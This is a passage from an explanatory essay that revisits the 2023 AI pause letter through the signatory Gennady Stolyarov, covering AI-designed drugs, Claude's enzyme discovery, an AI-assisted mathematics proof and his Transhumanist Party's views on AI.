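Whether power has become more concentrated without a pause depends on how one measures it. When the signatories wrote, OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4. Control is now more widely spread, in that several American companies compete at the frontier and anyone can download a Chinese model that is not far behind. But the systems can do far more, and the strongest are not available to the public. For example, the research system involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The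 signatories' fear of "unelected tech leaders" has held up at least as well as the fear that a pause would hand power to governments.

### What AI has done for science and medicine

The development closest to Stolyarov's hopes is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a 2025 paper in Nature Medicine, Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a twelve-week trial with 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short.

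A pause would not have delayed this drug. Insilico was already testing it in people in early 2022, a year before GPT-4, and had designed it with specialised systems that the signatories did not propose to pause.

General-purpose models are a better test, since a pause would have delayed them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. If researchers had already made the finding, the loss from delaying Claude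 would have been smaller than Anthropic's account suggests.

Progress in mathematics has been clearer. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents worked out the proof under a mathematician's guidance. Stolyarov's belief that AI would speed up research looks sound. Results like this also make it hard to oppose a pause, as Reason did in 2023, by arguing that language models are too limited to matter.

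Stolyarov's larger hope, an end to the limit on lifespan, is still untested. None of these results has lengthened healthy life, though he had not expected the limit to end this soon. If every general-purpose model since GPT-4 had arrived six months later, Anthropic would have announced its enzyme system in March 2027 instead of September 2026. It is hard to name a patient who would have died from that delay, though delayed cures could still cause harm later.

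### Stolyarov and his party since 2023

The piece of Stolyarov's known writing closest in time to the letter is a comic story, "How Many Actuaries Does It Take to Change a Light Bulb?", which he entered in the Society of Actuaries' 2022–2023 fiction contest. It is a long exchange between a human actuary and ChatGPT. The actuary catches the chatbot advising a passenger in a self-driving car to drive safely, and eventually gets it to agree that, with a robot to do the work, the answer to the title's question is zero. At the end he has it flatter the contest's judges. Stolyarov was plainly more amused than alarmed by ChatGPT, though the story is hardly a policy statement.

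His party took automation more seriously in January 2024, when it invited the OmniFuturists, a group of futurist writers, to an online salon about their book on the "Economic Singularity". Eight contributors discussed how to respond to what the announcement called a possible "tidal wave of technological unemployment" in the near future. In 2017 Stolyarov had expected AI to threaten few professions for decades. The salon suggests that he had become less sure, but he may not have agreed with his guests, and the published summary contains none of his own views. Concern about unemployment is also different from concern about extinction, and a six-month pause would do little about job losses.

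Tom Ross won the party's presidential primary with 62 percent of the vote in May 2023, two months after the letter. He appointed an AI as a campaign manager to show his commitment to AI governance, and one of his three main initiatives was called "Artisanal Intelligence". He did not get onto the ballot in any state. In July 2024, Ross and his running mate, Daniel Twedt, answered the questions from a debate among minor-party candidates, in a video that Stolyarov posted in his magazine. The video's list of topics includes the Economic Singularity and "the best way AI can mature", but not an AI pause. Ross probably didn't want to stop the technology, since he gave an AI a job in his campaign, but he could still have supported a limit on training larger models.

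The party's rules leave room for AI members, and Stolyarov was willing to include artificial minds in politics. In the 2024 ballot positions, he noted that anyone or anything able to reason logically and express political views can become an allied member. He was also aware that somebody might use machines to manipulate politics, and he assured readers that "non-sentient bots" serving special interests had not voted in the party's elections.

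Stolyarov's most recent known publication on AI is *Gennady Stolyarov I and Gennady Stolyarov II Discuss the Progress of Information* (Stolyarov and Stolyarov, 2025), released in January 2025. It is a translation of a 2019 conversation with his grandfather, a pioneer of Soviet computing. The grandfather predicted personal AI assistants that would consult one another on their owners' behalf. Stolyarov said that people should own the data about them held by social networks and businesses, and that others should use it only with permission and for specified purposes. He did not apply this principle to the text that AI laboratories collect for training, but doing so could slow them down for much longer than six months.

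In an undated interview, *Future of the Transhumanist Party*, Stolyarov discussed reasons for pessimism about technology and the investor Peter Thiel's view that technological progress has stagnated. There is no known statement by him from 2025 or 2026 about pauses or superintelligence, but a remark could easily have gone unnoticed on his YouTube channel, which has about 4,400 subscribers.
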